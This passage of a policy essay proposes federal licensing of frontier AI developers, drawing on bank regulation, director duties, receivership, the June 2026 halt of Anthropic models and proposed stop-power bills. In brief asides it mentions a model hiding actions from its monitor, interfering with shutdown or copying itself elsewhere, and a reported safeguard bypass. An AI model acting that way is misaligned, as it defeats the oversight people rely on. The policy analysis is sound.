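The FDIC uses this power often, though not after every failure. In the years after 2008 it authorised suits against roughly 1,200 people over about 150 failed banks. In January 2025 it sued 17 former directors and officers of Silicon Valley Bank. Insurers pay much of what the FDIC recovers, and the money goes to the failed bank's creditors and the deposit insurance fund.

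A federal minimum would be useful for AI because developers can choose a state with lenient rules. But the FDIC's claim arises only after a bank has failed, and an AI developer could cause a catastrophe and stay in business. An AI agency would need the power to sue while the company was still operating, on behalf of the people harmed.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators often could not show which executive had been responsible for a bank's worst decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires banks to assign responsibility in advance. A regulator must approve each senior manager before he or she starts work, and the bank must give the regulator a statement of that person's responsibilities. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected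 of someone in that job.

Parliament originally intended managers to have to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't. The law that created the regime also made it a crime to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

Carlos Abarca's case is probably the closest to what an AI regulator would face. He was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system malfunctioned and locked many customers out of their accounts. In December 2022 regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The following April one of them fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. It didn't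 have to show that he had lied or gained anything.

The evidence on how well the regime works is weaker. In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published an evaluation based largely on surveys and interviews. About 95 percent of the firms that responded said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But these firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. The evaluation shows that banks changed their paperwork and probably their conversations, but it can't show whether they took less risk. In July 2025 the British government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden.

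An AI licence could easily copy the statements of responsibility. One named executive might answer for the security of model weights, another for tests before release and a third for the emergency shutdown. If someone stole the weights, investigators would know whom to question first. But executives might spend their time collecting signed assurances from subordinates, to protect themselves in case of an inquiry, instead of looking for faults.

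### Nineteenth-century bankers and their wives' money

It is hard to test whether personal liability makes bankers more careful, because a cautious person may choose a job with more liability or a bank with less risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) avoids this problem by studying New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. These bankers typically owned shares in their own banks and could lose more than the shares if the bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married after a certain date, so only bankers who had married earlier could lose their wives' money as well as their own.

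Banks whose managers married after the laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were more likely to keep extending bad loans and to break lending rules, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The difference was largest where the wife came from a wealthy family, which supports the view that the money at stake caused the difference. The study also found no sign that protecting bankers increased investment in their counties, though a common argument for limited liability is that it encourages investment.

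The effect may be smaller in a modern company. A small-town banker made the loans himself, and no insurer covered his losses. An AI developer's directors have insurance and depend on the work of thousands of employees. The directors' savings are tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. Liability could still affect how carefully they read a safety report, but the study does not cover risks whose victims are strangers rather than the bank's creditors.

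### Whom bank and utility directors serve

Banks and utilities have public duties, but their directors mostly don't owe duties to the public. Bank directors, like other directors, owe their duties to their company and its shareholders, and regulators restrain them from outside. Utility directors are in much the same position, since the duty to serve customers falls on the company.

An old provision of the national banking laws comes closer to a duty to the public. It makes directors who knowingly violate the statute, or let others do so, personally liable for the resulting losses of the bank, its shareholders or "any other person". In *Chesbrough v. Woodworth* (1917), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a director in favour of a man who had relied on false reports of the bank's condition when he bought its shares. An AI charter could include similar wording, which would let victims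 sue directors who knowingly broke its terms, but not directors who were only careless.

Victims can also acquire the company's own claims against its directors. PG&E's bankruptcy plan gave a trust for fire victims the company's right to sue its former directors and officers over the Camp Fire and earlier fires. The trust settled those claims for $117 million in 2022. It received them only because PG&E was bankrupt and owed the victims billions of dollars.

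Boards usually act for shareholders, which can be dangerous in banking. *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) examined the share returns of 164 large banks in 32 countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards before the crisis had lower returns during it. Governance scores were available for only part of the sample, and the correlation can't show that the boards caused the losses. One plausible explanation is that these boards took risks that shareholders wanted at the time but that turned out badly. Banks with more capital and more deposit funding did better, so changing directors' duties would be a poor substitute for capital rules.

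### Proposals for a wider duty

Macey and O'Hara argued in *The Corporate Governance of Banks* (2003) that bank directors should owe duties to creditors as well as shareholders. Depositors and other lenders supply most of a bank's money but share none of the gains from a successful gamble. If the law recognised such a duty, creditors or a receiver could presumably seek damages from directors who gambled with the creditors' money. The idea doesn't carry over well to AI, because a developer's main creditors are its lenders and suppliers, and a duty to creditors would not cover people killed in an epidemic.

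Schwarcz's proposal fits AI better. In *Misalignment* (2016) he argued that managers of financial firms whose failure could damage the whole economy should owe society a "public governance duty" not to take excessive risks. He considered enforcement by the government and by members of the public. A manager would have to count the expected harm to outsiders as well as the expected profit. For a bank, regulators can at least estimate that harm by studying earlier crises, but a jury deciding whether a 1-in-10,000 risk of an AI catastrophe was excessive would have almost no evidence to use.

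*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) starts from the shareholders' own interests. Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so they lose if one company gains by damaging the others. Suppose an early release is expected to add $20 billion to a developer's value but has a 1 percent chance of wiping $3 trillion off the value of other companies, an expected loss of $30 billion. An investment fund that owns 5 percent of every company would expect to gain $1 billion on the developer and lose $1.5 billion on the rest, so it would want the developer to wait.

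They therefore argue that directors of systemically important financial firms should lose some of the protection of the business judgment rule and face limited personal liability for careless risk-taking. Their argument appeals to people who accept shareholder primacy, but it works less well for a developer whose founder has most of his wealth in the company. It also leaves out harm that doesn't affect share prices, including most harm to people who own no shares.

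Omarova (2017) proposes that the government hold a "golden share" in each systemically important bank. The share would pay no ordinary profit but would let officials take part in management when the bank's conduct threatened the financial system. They could do so without suing the directors, proving negligence or waiting for a disaster.

Officials could use a golden share for purposes other than safety. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel. Within months the company reversed a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected. The reversal may have been good for the plant's workers, but it had no obvious connection to national security. A golden share in an AI developer could give a president similar influence over the content of its models' answers, unless the statute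 limited the share's powers to named safety decisions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, a 2018 bill that Congress never passed, would have required American companies in any industry to hold a federal charter if their annual revenue exceeded $1 billion. Their directors would have had to consider workers, customers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders, and their employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the board. The federal government could have revoked a company's charter at a state attorney general's request if the company had repeatedly and egregiously broken the law.

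The bill borrowed its public-benefit duty from state laws on benefit corporations, which are profit-making companies with a stated social purpose. These laws generally allow shareholders, but not the people the duty is meant to benefit, to enforce it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares to sue or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) concludes that such companies can use the public as a pretext for pursuing profit, and that the legal form will do little to stop them.

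### Safety committees and public seats

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing the board's structure while leaving directors' basic duty unchanged. State law would require AI start-ups to have a board committee of three independent safety experts, modelled on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. The committee would recommend a compliance framework, require regular audits and hold managers accountable for the results.

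The committee that Fan and Nguyen propose would bring expertise onto boards that may lack it, but they describe it as serving "the benefit of the shareholders" and propose no new right to sue. A shareholder could still bring a suit like the one against Blue Bell, though having the committee would help the directors defeat it. The proposal covers start-ups rather than established companies such as Google, and a start-up could avoid a single state's rule by incorporating elsewhere. A federal licence condition would cover established companies too, and would apply wherever a developer was incorporated.

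A committee also needs information that the chief executive doesn't control. In 2024, OpenAI's leadership appointed the internal group that decided which safety warnings reached the board, as Caputo (2024) explained in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. The group's members served one-year terms and had no protection against removal. Caputo proposed having the board ratify appointments, protecting safety staff from dismissal and setting aside money for their work that didn't depend on the company's growth. His model was the Federal Reserve, whose governors have 14-year terms and don't rely on Congress for funding. These changes would have helped at Blue Bell, where managers reportedly didn't pass bad news on to the board.

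Other proposals change who sits on the board. Jayapal's charter, for example, would include union and public seats. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that the government appoint one or a few directors, but not a majority, to give regulators information and some voice on the board. They also mention directors chosen by employees or AI safety organisations. A minority of directors can't vote down a release, but they can ask awkward questions, record their objections in the minutes and, if the licence allows, report them to the agency.

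The record of government-appointed directors is discouraging. The president could appoint 5 of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored mortgage company. President Bush left those seats empty from 2004, and the government had to take over the company in September 2008.

Whether employees would favour restraint is also uncertain. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. According to Fan and Nguyen, those who signed the letter rejected arguments that OpenAI was moving too quickly without considering safety. Employees who own shares have much the same reason as outside investors to want an early release. But employees may also be the first to notice a danger, so protecting those who report one could be more useful than giving employees board seats.

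*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studies a 1994 German reform that ended compulsory worker seats on the boards of new stock corporations but kept them at older ones. It compares companies founded just before and after the change and finds that giving workers a third of the seats barely affected wages and led companies to invest more. The study didn't measure safety, but it suggests that a few worker seats would neither seriously harm investors nor transfer much power.

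Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Germany's two-board system to AI. He proposes a new type of Delaware company with a management board, a separate technical oversight board and compulsory checks at set stages of development. Volkswagen had two boards when it cheated on its emissions tests. Workers' representatives held half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony appointed two of the other members. Carter's oversight board might be more effective because it would have technical expertise and a legal duty to review systems, but it would still have to find out what the engineers were doing.

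OpenAI already has an arrangement that goes further than most of these proposals. The company began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to its restructuring in 2025. That October it agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit that controls the company has a safety committee that can halt a release. The attorneys general have this influence because they oversee charities, so they could not demand the same from Google or Meta, but a licence could impose these terms on every developer.

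These arrangements give very different people the power to act when directors fail.

| Arrangement | Who can act | Against what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee (Fan and Nguyen) | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | A board that makes no good-faith effort to oversee safety | Money for the company |
| Protected safety staff (Caputo) | The board | Pressure from the chief executive | Keeping the staff and their budget in place |
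| A few government directors (McDonnell and Rozenshtein) | Those directors | Any decision that reaches the board | Information and a minority vote |
| Public governance duty (Schwarcz) | The government, perhaps the public | Excessive risk to society | Probably damages |
| OpenAI's 2025 commitments | Two state attorneys general | Putting profit before the mission in a safety decision | Probably a court order |
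| Removal power adapted from banking | The licensing agency | A serious breach by a culpable person | Suspension or a ban |

### Directors with many masters

Critics of wider duties argue that they make directors harder to hold to account. In 2019, when 181 American chief executives promised to serve all their companies' stakeholders, an association of large investors replied that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." For example, an AI developer's board might have to decide whether to postpone a model for three months. Shareholders want to release it now, safety researchers want to wait, hospitals want access, and employees fear redundancies if sales fall. Directors who must consider all these groups can justify either choice by pointing to one of them. If the decision turns out badly, a judge would struggle to say that they weighed the interests wrongly.

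There is some evidence for this worry. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities. The directors negotiated good prices for shareholders, and often payments or continued jobs for executives. They rarely obtained any protection for the other groups the law let them consider, even though such sales can lead to layoffs.

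One reply to the charge that a wider duty is unworkable is that directors already have to balance conflicting interests. Shareholders disagree about whether to take profits now or invest for later, and founders and pension funds may want different things. The business judgment rule lets the board decide how to balance these interests. But this reply doesn't show that courts would enforce a wider duty. A court that defers to the board on profits would probably defer to it on public safety too, and directors could then ignore the public without consequences.

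A better reply is to narrow the duty. The law could forbid directors to approve training or release if they know that doing so would expose outsiders to a serious risk of mass death or injury that the company's safeguards don't control, or if they have deliberately avoided finding out. Within that limit they could go on serving shareholders, and the law wouldn't have to tell them to advance the welfare of humanity. OpenAI's rule about safety decisions is similar because it gives directors one objective at a time.

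A licensing agency should enforce this duty, because shareholders may profit from a breach and most victims can't sue before they are hurt. Banning directors who breach it would probably be more useful than making them pay large damages. No director could pay for a catastrophe, and the threat of ruin over an honest mistake might drive away the cautious people a board needs. Damages would still make sense for directors who knowingly broke a licence condition, as the old banking statute provides.

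The agency might not be able to judge how likely a model is to cause a disaster, so it would also need something easier to check, such as whether the directors had answered the safety team's warnings. A licence condition could require the board to read the safety team's report, and any objection from outside evaluators, before voting on a release. If the directors overruled the safety team, they would have to explain why in a signed statement and send it to the agency before the release.

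## Suspending or withdrawing a licence

If directors overrule their safety team and the agency thinks they are wrong, the agency can take away the company's licence as a last resort. The threat restrains a developer only if the developer believes it. The hypothetical company in the insurance example had $50 billion of equity and didn't want to spend $0.6 billion a year on a precaution. If losing the licence would wipe out that equity, the precaution is worth buying when skipping it carries more than a 1.2 percent yearly chance of losing the licence. But if hospitals, banks and government offices use the company's models every day, its managers may think the chance is close to zero.

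Suppose a company's breach exposes the public to an expected $5 billion of harm, and closing the company overnight would cost its customers $20 billion. An official who cares about the public will leave it open, and the company can predict this, so it has little reason to believe a threat of closure. If the agency could keep customers supplied and so cut the cost of disruption to $2 billion, closure would become the better choice and the company would believe the threat.

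American regulators faced this problem with TD Bank, one of the country's ten largest banks. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to launder money, and the group agreed to pay about $3 billion. The OCC capped the size of the group's American banking business but let the bank keep its charter.

### How regulators close a bank

Regulators close smaller banks fairly often, and a 1991 statute sets the capital levels at which they intervene. A bank that falls below the minimum capital ratio must submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, usually within 45 days, and can't grow freely in the meantime. If its capital keeps falling, regulators can make it sell shares or replace its managers. Once its tangible equity is down to 2 percent of its total assets, they normally have 90 days to put it into receivership, in which a public authority takes control of a failed firm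 and sells, continues or winds up its business.

Acting before a bank runs out of money reduces the deposit insurer's loss. A timetable also makes it harder for officials to put off an unpleasant decision, but it depends on accurate measurement. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital was well above the minimum until the week it failed, because accounting rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds.

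The FDIC, as receiver, usually asks other banks for secret bids before the closure. The regulator often closes the bank on a Friday, and the buyer reopens the branches on Monday. Depositors keep their insured money, while shareholders normally lose everything. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can open a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that carries on the failed bank's business, initially for up to two years. Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank opened on the Monday after the closure, and First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later. To keep the bank running, the FDIC had offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay.

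The largest banks must also write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how to wind them up. A plan identifies the services that have to continue, the parts a buyer might want, and the staff and computer systems each part needs. Regulators can punish a bank for a bad plan. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying nonbank companies until it fixed its plan.

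### When a power supplier fails

British households buy electricity from suppliers that mostly don't own the wires. When a supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can revoke its licence and appoint another supplier to take over its customers without interrupting their electricity. Ofgem often needed this power after wholesale gas prices soared in 2021 and nearly 30 suppliers failed in about a year. The National Audit Office estimated that these failures, excluding Bulb's, would cost customers £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household.

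Bulb had about 1.6 million customers, too many to hand to a competitor at short notice. A court-appointed administrator ran it with government money for a year, until Octopus Energy took over the customers.

California can't replace PG&E so easily, because PG&E owns the wires. As the company prepared to leave bankruptcy in 2020, the state set up a six-step process that begins with closer oversight and can end with PG&E losing its licence. The legislature also authorised a nonprofit, Golden State Energy, that could take over the network. In April 2021 the state commission put PG&E on the first step because the company had not prioritised clearing trees near its most dangerous lines, and kept it there until December 2022. The commission has never used the last step, but PG&E can no longer assume the state has no other owner in mind.

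### Closing a frontier developer

Unlike a failed bank's mortgages, which are still sound loans under a new owner, a dangerous model remains just as dangerous whoever runs it. The receiver of an AI developer would therefore have to decide which models can safely stay in service and which must be shut down.

Someone would then have to take custody of the weights. Moving them to a government laboratory would create another copy that thieves could steal. It may be safer to leave the files encrypted where they are, give the keys to the receiver, and require two officials to use them. The receiver would also have to find copies at cloud companies that offer the developer's models, and preserve the stopped model so that investigators could study it. If the developer had published the weights, the receiver could do nothing about copies already downloaded.

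Selling the company would also be a problem, because the most likely buyer is another frontier developer, which might use the suspended model to train its own. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would make an emergency order binding on anyone who took over the developer's business. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A licensing law could go further and let the receiver sell the customer contracts and the safe models while keeping the dangerous one.

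Existing customers could keep using the safe models for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while they looked for another supplier. A hospital that used the suspended model to summarise patients' notes would switch to an older one, which might write worse summaries. The developer's continuity plan should name the replacement for each important use. The agency could test the plan by making the developer switch a tenth of its traffic to the older model for an hour.

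The receiver would need the engineers who run the servers and monitor for misuse, so it should be able to offer them a bonus for staying, as the FDIC did. Researchers are harder to keep, and many would probably join competitors. Withdrawing one company's licence therefore wouldn't remove their knowledge from the industry, though their new employers would also be bound by licence conditions.

A receiver for an AI developer would need special legal powers over its computing contracts. As receiver of a bank, the FDIC can cancel contracts it finds burdensome and pay only limited damages. It can also hold most suppliers to contracts that would otherwise let them leave when the bank failed. With the same powers, the AI developer's receiver could keep enough chips to serve existing customers and give up the rest. The data-centre owners would then lose much of the money the developer had promised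 them, so they would have good reason to lobby against closing it.

If the safe models cost $30 million a day to run and customers pay $20 million, running them for 180 days would leave a shortfall of $1.8 billion. A licence could require the developer to set that much aside where its creditors couldn't reach it. This reserve would be far smaller than a fund to compensate for a catastrophe, and a frontier developer could probably afford it.

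### Sanctions that leave customers connected

Even with a good plan, the threat of closing one of the largest developers might not be credible. If a company with 40 percent of the market stopped serving its customers, its competitors would have to handle two-thirds more business on chips that may already be in use. The government may itself be a customer. Officials become less willing to withdraw the licence each time another hospital or bank adopts the company's models, even if the company is no safer than before.

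A smaller penalty that officials would impose can therefore restrain a developer more than a larger one that they wouldn't. If the hypothetical company sees a 1 percent chance of losing its $50 billion, its expected loss is $0.5 billion, which is too little to justify the $0.6 billion precaution. A 50 percent chance of a $5 billion sanction raises the expected loss to $2.5 billion, so the company will pay for the precaution.

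The Federal Reserve imposed a sanction of this kind on Wells Fargo in February 2018, after the scandal over unauthorised accounts. It barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and kept the cap until June 2025. Customers kept their accounts, but the bank missed seven years of growth open to its competitors.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a ban on training a larger model until it had corrected the breach. Existing customers would lose nothing, but the company would fall behind its competitors, and the pressure to keep up with them probably led to the breach. The agency could also forbid it to take new customers, limit a risky function to vetted users or order it to return to an earlier model. If the model already in service was the danger, such measures wouldn't be enough, and the agency would have to shut the model down even if it allowed the company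 to stay in business.

### The halt of June 2026

The US government has already made a developer withdraw two models, though it had no licensing law for AI and no plan for customers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

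Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. The regulation was an odd choice because the order covered foreigners from every country and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

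It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Commerce's rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempts compiled software, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

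The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because no official had to publish the evidence or defend it at a hearing.

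Customers had to find and disable or reroute every program that called the two models, including connections that automatically selected the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that even switching to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 might require a fresh review of data rules and promises to clients. Rozenshtein observed that the ban on foreign employees might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

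The government soon relaxed the order. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were around 100 of them. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was due back the next day, 19 days after the letter. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to add new filters against harmful cyber requests and give the government early access to future models. The filters temporarily diverted some ordinary coding work to Opus 4.8.

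Altman's company had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The episode suggests that the government can stop a model quickly and win concessions by doing so. But it was a mild test of the larger threat. The models were newly launched, so most customers could return to what they had used shortly before, and Anthropic kept the rest of its business. Even then, the first organisations to regain access were those running or defending critical infrastructure. The government also had reasons to settle, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

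### Stop powers in the current bills

The three proposals whose coverage was compared earlier would also give the government an explicit power to stop a model.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | An imminent catastrophic risk |
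| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce |
| Speed | Immediate order | Once the judge rules | Immediate provisional order for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Appeal | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeals court | The judge hears the case before any halt | Official hearing first; a court can usually review only a final order |

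As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Kill Switch Act would let the department order a halt only after an incident. Tests showing that a model could design a deadly virus would not be enough. The incident need not be harmful, though. A model hiding an action from its monitoring system, or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, would count. Unintended behaviour would also count if it killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of economic damage.

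Another gap is that the bill excludes structured testing. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

Anthropic's draft would let the government act before anyone was hurt, but only if a model risked causing more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says that outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge to grant an injunction. Baker Botts says that all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Published accounts of the draft mention no deadline for the judge and no special appeal,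 though a company can ordinarily appeal against an injunction.

The Kill Switch Act would give the company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration while the halt continued. The department would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the original order. The bill sets no expiry date for the halt but requires the department's action to be proportionate. The company would have to tell users how the order might affect them.

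The June order would have fared differently under each proposal. It probably wouldn't have met the Kill Switch Act's test, because it responded to a technique for bypassing the safeguards and not to an incident. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence that the technique threatened mass harm. The FRONTIER Act would have allowed an immediate provisional order, and the whole 19 days could have passed before any court could review it, except on constitutional grounds. But the Secretary would have had to describe the danger and state the conditions for ending the order. The bill would also forbid officials from using another law, such as export control law, to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

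Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a hostile administration, which they have reason to fear after the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. But waiting for approval could be dangerous if a model were already copying itself to other computers. A licensing law could let the agency stop a model immediately for seven days, on written evidence of an incident or imminent danger, and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

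The penalty for ignoring the order also has to exceed the profit from ignoring it. The Kill Switch Act's maximum is $20 million a day, or $140 million a week. That would deter a company that loses $100 million of profit each week its model is off, but not one that loses $200 million. The FRONTIER Act has a lower daily maximum of $10 million, but a person who wilfully breaks an order could spend up to ten years in prison.

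## Whether a licence joins a mandate to a change of purpose

A developer that obeys a stop order only because the fine is larger than the profit has not changed its purpose, and it will release its next model as soon as the law allows. A licence that works only through such penalties is only a uniform mandate. It joins a mandate to a change of purpose only if it also changes what directors pursue where no rule applies, and few current proposals would do that.

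### Rules, personal accountability and purpose

A rules-only licence sets conditions on what a company does and penalties for the company if it breaks them. An accountability licence also sets penalties for the people in charge. A purpose licence also changes the directors' objective, so that they must give weight to the interests of people outside the company even when the company has met every condition.

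Most of the detailed proposals contain only operating rules and would not change a developer's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach would cover a developer's procedures, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets, but not its directors' objective. A framework from the advocacy group ARI (2026) would have a regulator set minimum safety standards and examine every covered developer from the outset. The FRONTIER Act's safety frameworks and audits are also operating rules. A licence could include any of these as conditions.

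The October opinion article in Common Dreams describes an accountability licence. Its author wants Congress to consider making executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings, and would stop the company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. The author admits that this would be out of place in an ordinary industry. Anthropic's proposed transparency rules include a much milder version, in which each company would name one officer primarily responsible for carrying out its safety framework.

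Personal liability makes directors take the rules more seriously, but it does not change their goals when they choose between lawful options. If two release dates are both legal, a director who fears prison can still choose the more profitable one.

The clearest example of a licence that would change a company's purpose is an option that McDonnell and Rozenshtein call extreme. Under it, only companies with an approved governance structure could develop AI, and a federal regulator could revoke their charters. Ordinary safety regulation would still apply. A licence would have a similar effect if it held every developer to the promise OpenAI made in 2025 to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

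Jayapal's charter is harder to classify. Its quarterly certifications and criminal penalties belong to an accountability licence. Its board seats for outsiders and her wish that companies serve the public instead of their shareholders point towards a purpose licence. But the duty to identify and prevent public harm, as Broadband Breakfast reports it, falls on the company. Unless the eventual bill also changes the directors' own duties, which it could do in one sentence, the union's representative on the board would owe the same loyalty to the company and its shareholders as the other directors.

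A state could change directors' duties without requiring a licence, but a company that disliked the change could incorporate in another state. Pistor warns in *Re-imagining Stakeholder Governance* that companies can use this competition between states to resist reform, although she also thinks variety among states encourages innovation. A federal licence would apply the new duties to a company wherever it incorporated.

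### Two developers in a race

Jayapal's office says the companies that control AI are locked in "a dangerous race to the bottom". A small model with invented numbers shows how a rule and a duty together might stop such a race.

Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 6. If both are fast, they spend more and gain no lead, so each earns 4. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one earns 8 and the careful one earns 2.

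Without a penalty or a wider duty, a company earns 2 more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival is fast. Both companies therefore choose to be fast and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful.

Now suppose that a regulator catches a fast developer with probability *q* and fines it *F*. Its directors also count the harm to the public, *H*, and give it a weight *w*. A weight of 0 means they ignore it, and a weight of 1 means they treat a dollar of public harm like a dollar of lost profit. As the directors see it, their choices are now worth:

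| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 6 | 2 |
| **Be fast** | 8 − *qF* − *wH* | 4 − *qF* − *wH* |

Being careful is better in the first column if 6 is more than 8 − *qF* − *wH*, and in the second if 2 is more than 4 − *qF* − *wH*. Both conditions reduce to the same one:

***qF* + *wH* > 2**

If a developer faces a 10 percent chance of a fine of 10, the expected fine, *qF*, is 1. If its directors' concern for the public puts a weight of 0.4 on a harm of 3, *wH* is 1.2. Neither is enough to deter a developer on its own, but together they come to 2.2, and both developers choose to be careful.

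| Case | *qF* | *wH* | Total | Both developers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and duty | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | careful |
| Rule, indifferent boards | 1 | 0 | 1 | fast |
| Duty, conduct the regulator can't see | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | fast |
| The same, with *w* raised to 0.7 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | careful |
| Indifferent boards, with *F* raised to 21 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | careful |

When *q* is 0, the company never expects to pay a fine, so only the duty can work, and the directors have to give public harm a weight *w* of more than two-thirds. When *w* is 0, the duty has no effect and the fine has to exceed 20.

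Personal accountability adds to the penalty. If a director must pay a fine *P* herself when the regulator catches the company, the expected penalty rises from *qF* to *q*(*F* + *P*), where *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the company's fine. This may be very effective, since a modest personal fine can worry her more than a huge one on the company. But the expected penalty is still zero when *q* is 0, so an accountability licence strengthens the mandate without adding a change of purpose.

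The model also covers the case where only one company changes its purpose. Suppose *qF* is 1 and one board counts public harm at 1.2 while the other ignores it. The first board chooses to be careful, and its company earns 2. The second chooses to be fast, and its company earns 7 after the expected fine. Investors in the careful company would have got 3 if it had raced too, so they have reason to want different directors. If a licence gave both boards the same concern, each company would earn 6.

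McDonnell and Rozenshtein make the same point about real developers. For-profit rivals can promise investors higher returns and lure away engineers. That competition disappears if the law lets only companies with approved governance develop AI, although companies could still move abroad.

The threshold of 2 depends on the invented earnings. If a lone fast developer earned 9 instead of 8, overtaking a careful rival would add 3, while keeping up with a fast one would still add 2. A total deterrent of 2.2 would then leave one developer careful and the other fast. A licence would need a stronger penalty or duty in a market where the leader takes most of the profit than in one that several companies share.

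### What gives directors a different objective

A legislature can set *F* and pay for enough inspectors to raise *q*, but *w* is harder to set. If the regulator can't see what a company is doing, a court usually can't either, so a legal duty affects hidden conduct only if the directors sincerely accept it.

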